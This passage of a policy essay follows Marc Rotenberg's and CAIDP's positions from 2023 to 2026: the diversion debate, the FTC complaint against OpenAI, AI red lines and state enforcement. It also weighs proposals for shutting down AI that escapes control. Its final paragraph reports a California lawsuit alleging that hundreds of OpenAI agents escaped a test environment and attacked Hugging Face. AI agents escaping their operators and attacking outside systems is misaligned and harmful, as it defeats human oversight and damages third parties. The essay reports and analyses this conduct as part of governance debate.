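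There is a reasonable defence of Rotenberg's decision to sign. He supported a pause, and even the letter's critics agreed with some of its other recommendations. People who work in coalitions often sign texts they would have written differently. Whether signing was worth it depends largely on whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms.

### Testing the claim of diversion

Bender and Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threats are existing ones, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cited that article as an example of the claim that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms. They tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800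 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

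Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the diversion claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. Most of the estimated effects were in the opposite direction:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
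| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some results would look significant by luck. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact, the paper's best evidence for diversion, narrowly missed the usual threshold and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, both about what AI could do and about what was likely to happen.

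The experiments are good evidence that reading about catastrophe does not make people dismiss present harms, at least not right away. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating them as proof that the diversion claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in comments published by the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Reading a few headlines in an experiment is very different from following years of news coverage. The ratings also did not force a choice, since a participant could rate both kinds of risk highly.

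Funders and lawmakers do have to choose which AI risks to address, because a foundation can spend a grant only once and a legislative committee has time for only so many hearings. A senator might worry equally about biased hiring software and uncontrollable AI, yet hold hearings only on the second. A small number of people make these decisions, and their views may differ from the public's.

*Nature*'s editors argued in *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) that doomsday talk lets company executives and technologists dominate the debate over regulation. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that existential risk had by then been discussed in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. But these discussions do not show that other risks received less attention. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) examines how ideas about AI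 risk influence governance priorities, but it analyses three manifesto-like texts, which cannot show how governments divided their time or money.

### AlgorithmWatch's position in 2025

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for rights and accountability in the use of AI, still makes the diversion argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the group takes long-term risks seriously but does not want superintelligence to dominate policy. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because this turns a political choice about which systems to build into a technical problem of making them safe.

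Loi and colleagues mainly object to calculations that multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. If preventing extinction would protect an almost unlimited number of future people, even a 1 percent chance of doing so appears to outweigh any harm to people today. They reply that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. They also suggest that such violations could weaken democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against existential threats, so protecting rights might reduce catastrophic risk. They suspect there is a bias against such complicated causes, but acknowledge that this needs more research.

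This is a strong criticism of one method, but neither the letter nor Rotenberg's complaint uses that method. Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermism suits AI companies because it focuses on risks that do not threaten their current business. That argument does not fit the letter well, since the Institute asked companies to stop training their next products.

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. People concerned with AI safety therefore had money and access to lawmakers, but this does not show that present harms received less funding or attention as a result. Open Philanthropy might not have funded work on discrimination or labour instead,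 and Loi and colleagues do not identify anything that Heinrich neglected. A better test would compare grants, hearings and enforcement budgets before and after existential risk became prominent.

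## Rotenberg's position after the letter, 2023 to 2026

Rotenberg agreed with both sides of the dispute over the letter. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Expert* in May 2023, he said he had signed the letter and called it "controversial" because it tended to focus on long-term existential risks. He agreed with the eminent computer scientists who warned of losing control, saying, "I think there's a real risk of loss of control." But he also agreed with the AI Now Institute and DAIR, which both included critics of the letter, that people had to solve the problems of systems already in use.

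### What Rotenberg meant by losing control

Here Rotenberg endorsed the letter's main fear more directly than in anything he had said in March. In the second part of the interview, Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence History, How It Embeds Bias, Displaces Workers, as Congress Lags* (2023), he explained the worry through chess, the subject of his early work on AI. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, programmers could trace the decision tree behind a move and add expert knowledge where the program played badly. In 2017 AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, the leading program of the older kind. People could not work out why AlphaZero had chosen particular moves. Rotenberg asked whether anyone would want such a system to advise a president during a global conflict.

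Rotenberg's AlphaZero example is more about unexplained decisions than loss of control. Nobody fully understood the program's moves, but its makers could switch it off whenever they liked. The two problems are connected, because it is hard to correct a system that you do not understand. Even so, someone could share his worry about unexplained decisions and find the letter's fear of losing control of civilisation far-fetched. Rotenberg said he accepted that fear too, but his examples were mostly about officials who rely on results they cannot check.

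Rotenberg endorsed keeping "a human in the loop" in his 2021 exchange with Ben Shneiderman, but later said he had moved away from that idea. He described a judge who receives a program's recommendation of six months in prison for a young white man and nine months for a young Black man. The judge cannot see how the program reached either figure, and experts vouch for it, so the judge becomes a rubber stamp. Rotenberg preferred "AI-in-the-loop, humans in charge". He said "we just take the AI away" if the judge cannot understand and justify the result.

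Rotenberg's new rule is stricter than the termination obligation, which applies only once human control is no longer possible. Under the new rule, a court would stop using a program as soon as the responsible person could not justify its output. This makes sense for prison sentences, but as a general rule for language models it would forbid a great deal, since even their developers cannot fully explain most of what they produce.

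### The FTC investigation

CAIDP waited months for a response to its complaint. In an undated statement, probably from before July 2023, its representative told the FTC that "we have not even received an acknowledgement" and asked whether the agency had opened an investigation. CAIDP filed a supplement with new evidence on 10 July. Three days later, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the *Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information. CAIDP described this as "the investigation CAIDP requested" and thought the FTC's questions closely matched its own concerns.

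The timing does not prove that CAIDP caused the investigation. *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI*, by the law firm Rothwell Figg, notes that the investigation also followed several class actions against OpenAI in the previous month and many FTC warnings to AI companies. Three days was very little time to prepare an investigation in response to the supplement, so any influence probably came from the March complaint. The similar subject matter is some evidence of influence, but by the summer of 2023 anyone investigating ChatGPT would have asked about privacy and false statements.

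The FTC's questions were also narrower than the complaint. The agency asked whether OpenAI had engaged in "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices" or deceived people about risks of harm, including harm to their reputations. Hamilton (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC over whether it violated consumer protection*, described the focus as scraping public data and publishing false information. None of this concerns power-seeking or loss of control. But the FTC also asked how OpenAI developed and trained its models and assessed their risks, so an investigation into consumer harm could have gathered information relevant to catastrophic risk too.

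CAIDP tried again in November with a 37-page second supplement. It described enforcement by agencies in other countries, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments that CAIDP said OpenAI had failed to keep. In a letter to FTC chair Lina Khan, CAIDP quoted President Biden's new executive order on AI, which promised that the government would enforce existing consumer protection laws. CAIDP wanted the FTC to move the investigation forward and order safeguards for ChatGPT.

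CAIDP was still dissatisfied more than two years after the original filing. In May 2025, Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph complained of "the FTC's inaction on ChatGPT and OpenAI" in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*. The original filing may have helped start an investigation, but by then it had not produced the halt Rotenberg had asked for.

### Existential risk and identity checks

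Rotenberg became more critical of the attention to existential risk in the autumn of 2023, when the British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety. He and Merve Hickok advised the hosts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UK AI Summit*, warning that "in the rush to address existential risk" governments might ignore how AI already affected decisions in housing, credit, employment, education and criminal justice.

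This version of the diversion claim concerns a government's agenda, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test. Rotenberg and Hickok still wanted the summit to discuss severe risks. They called reducing risk "a top priority" and asked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to add bias, equity and accountability to the discussion.

On 31 October, 23 members of Congress wrote to Vice President Kamala Harris, who was about to attend the summit (Senator Markey's office, 2023). They cited the essay in asking her to keep fundamental rights central, and listed the same five areas of life. The summit was mainly about the most capable models, including risks to biosecurity and loss of human control, but the British government had also planned a roundtable on risks to society, which the members praised.

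Rotenberg and Hickok's second, more original argument was that governments might end up collecting biometric data from the public while leaving AI systems unregulated. They pointed out that countries that emphasised safety and security were also requiring AI users to identify themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, supported identity requirements too, and another of Altman's companies was trying to build a global database of eye scans.

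A safety measure can do harm even if it works, so this objection would stand even if the warnings about catastrophe were entirely correct. The choice of measure also matters. Identity checks could help the police trace a person who used a chatbot to plan a biological attack, but they would do nothing about a model that escaped its operators. Rotenberg and Hickok did not weigh the potential benefit to police. They wanted governments to drop user identification and develop technology that needs less personal data. A compromise would be to check only people who want access to unusually dangerous capabilities, which would leave most users anonymous.

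### The essay on a false choice

Rotenberg made his most puzzling statement about the letter in December 2023, in *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, published in The Hill. He wrote the article with Okezue Bell, a Stanford student who led the campaign group Fidutam. They began with the letter and its 33,000 signatories. They described its kind of AI safety as "rooted in a philosophy called longtermism", which they said promotes the welfare of future generations "even in lieu of the currently living population".

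Bell and Rotenberg then repeated several criticisms of longtermism. They mentioned objections from Timnit Gebru and others in AI ethics, a racist email by Nick Bostrom, and the view that longtermism is "eugenicist" because it dehumanises disadvantaged groups. They also wrote that funders such as Open Philanthropy were drawing money away from AI ethics. They thought the idea of AI catastrophe was becoming more credible as the technology improved, but was "needlessly eclipsing" work on present dangers.

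Longtermists would object most to the words "in lieu of", since people can care about the long-run future without abandoning those alive today. Some longtermists hold the stronger view that effects on the far future matter most in nearly all important decisions, and Bell and Rotenberg's description is fairer to them. Bostrom's email, for which he has apologised, is a reason to criticise him but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

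Rotenberg himself is a counterexample to the idea that the letter's supporters were longtermists. He had signed it, and his stated reasons were about safeguards and human control. In their essay, Bell and Rotenberg named Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and others among the signatories, but neither the text nor the author notes mentioned that Rotenberg had signed.

It is impossible to tell which author wrote which sentence, or why they left out that Rotenberg had signed the letter. The harsher passages may be Bell's. Rotenberg had been open in May about signing, so he was hardly hiding it, and he did not call the pause a mistake in the essay. Even so, he put his name to an unflattering account of a campaign he had joined, and one sentence of disclosure would have helped readers judge it.

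The rest of the essay is closer to what Rotenberg had said in May. He and Bell thought Congress faced a "false choice" between present harms and future dangers, and they supported bills on both. One would have directed the FTC to require impact assessments of automated decisions. Another would have stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons. They thought both camps had neglected the problem of weapons.

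Bell and Rotenberg also welcomed draft guidance from the White House budget office that would require federal agencies to shut down AI systems that did not meet minimum standards. It covered both "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems. This is very close to Rotenberg's broad reading of the termination obligation in 2018. The guidance governed only the federal government's own systems, and Bell and Rotenberg acknowledged that it would not restrain the large AI companies.

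They are less convincing when they blame the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety for inaction in Congress, because they gave no example of a bill that failed because of it. Congress had found it difficult to regulate technology companies long before the argument about the pause letter. CAIDP's list of Rotenberg's commentaries includes "America Needs a Privacy Law" from 2018 and "A federal privacy law is desperately needed" from 2022.

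### Human rights alignment and red lines

In 2024 Rotenberg published the book chapter "Human Rights Alignment: The Challenge Ahead for AI Lawmakers". In AI safety research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend, but Rotenberg had been using the word in a legal sense. He said in 2023 that he and his colleagues had started CAIDP because of an "urgent need to align AI techniques with democratic values". CAIDP's annual index rates countries on how well their AI policies match those values.

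The two senses address different failures. A system could follow its operator's instructions perfectly and still violate human rights, for example by tracking a government's opponents. But even excellent laws on AI would not be enough if engineers had no reliable way to make a powerful model follow them, so aligning AI with human rights in Rotenberg's sense would still require the technical work.

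Rotenberg's main proposal from that year was for red lines. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, started from the protection of fundamental rights. They cited UNESCO's opposition to mass surveillance and social scoring, in which a government rates citizens on their behaviour, and the European Union's bans on several uses of AI, including some predictive policing and emotion recognition at work and in schools. They also drew on broader rules that the G7 countries had agreed in a process begun in Japan, which said that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that help terrorists or pose substantial risks to safety and security.

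Randolph and Rotenberg wanted two changes that would give such rules more force. Impact assessments should be able to end in a "go/no go" decision, as they do for environmental projects, and the new government AI safety institutes should be ready to prohibit the deployment of unsafe systems. Governments had set up those institutes to monitor advanced AI, so the second change would turn them into regulators. Together the proposals would cover more catastrophic risks than the list of banned uses suggests:

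| Proposed rule | Catastrophic risk it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on mass surveillance and social scoring | Lasting repression by a government | Governments would have to restrain themselves |
| Ban on AI that helps terrorists or criminals | Attacks with biological or other weapons | The same knowledge often has legitimate uses |
| "Go/no go" assessment | Any danger found before release | Assessors may miss a new kind of danger |
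| Termination obligation | Loss of control | Operators may be unable to stop the system |

The essay's comparison with other products is less helpful for the most extreme risks. Randolph and Rotenberg praised the US consumer safety agency for banning lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths, because waiting for "the bodies to pile up" would have been a failure of duty. Their reasoning is sensible, but the agency had evidence from actual deaths. With a system that could escape human control, the first serious accident might be too large to learn from. Regulators would have to act on tests and forecasts, and Randolph and Rotenberg did not explain how strong that evidence should be.

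The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, proposed a more precise rule. It calls for governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Rotenberg signed as an individual, as did Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the AI ethics scholar Kate Crawford. CAIDP is not among the organisations listed.

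The organisers give the example of a "termination principle" taken from the Universal Guidelines. It would prohibit developing AI systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing meaningful control. Unlike the original obligation, this version would require developers to ensure beforehand that the shutdown would work. The organisers also suggest national regulators with licensing powers and an international body to verify compliance. It would still be hard to prove before an emergency that nothing could prevent a shutdown.

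Rotenberg's signature does not commit him to every ban the organisers list as possible, since they say that the campaign does not endorse specific red lines and that their answers may not reflect each signatory's views. Their list includes bans on mass surveillance and on AI that copies itself without permission or helps people make weapons of mass destruction. But the organisers also say that six dangers came up independently at every workshop they held, and surveillance is not among them. This lends some support to Rotenberg's worry about neglected rights, although participants may have seen less need to discuss surveillance because UNESCO's members had already agreed to oppose it.

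### From federal to state enforcement

In May 2025 Rotenberg opposed a House of Representatives committee's proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. He and his colleagues argued that Congress would be removing protections without providing any of its own, and noted that 40 state attorneys general from both parties also objected. They accepted that national standards could be useful if states could go beyond them. They wrote "We now look to the states" because the FTC had not acted against OpenAI.

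They also argued that a single national rule might not suit every community because their risks differ. This argument is stronger for hiring software or policing than for catastrophic risk, since a dangerous model could harm people in every state. But one large state can protect the others if its rules change how a company builds its models, so there is a case for state action on both kinds of risk.

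The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* later reported that civil society groups overwhelmingly opposed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

California then tested whether existing state law could apply to a loss of control. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, after hundreds of its AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The suit avoids two of CAIDP's difficulties, because the attack has already happened and the nuisance claim can cover testing as well as products on sale.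 The attorney general must still prove the case. OpenAI told Boone (2026) that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).
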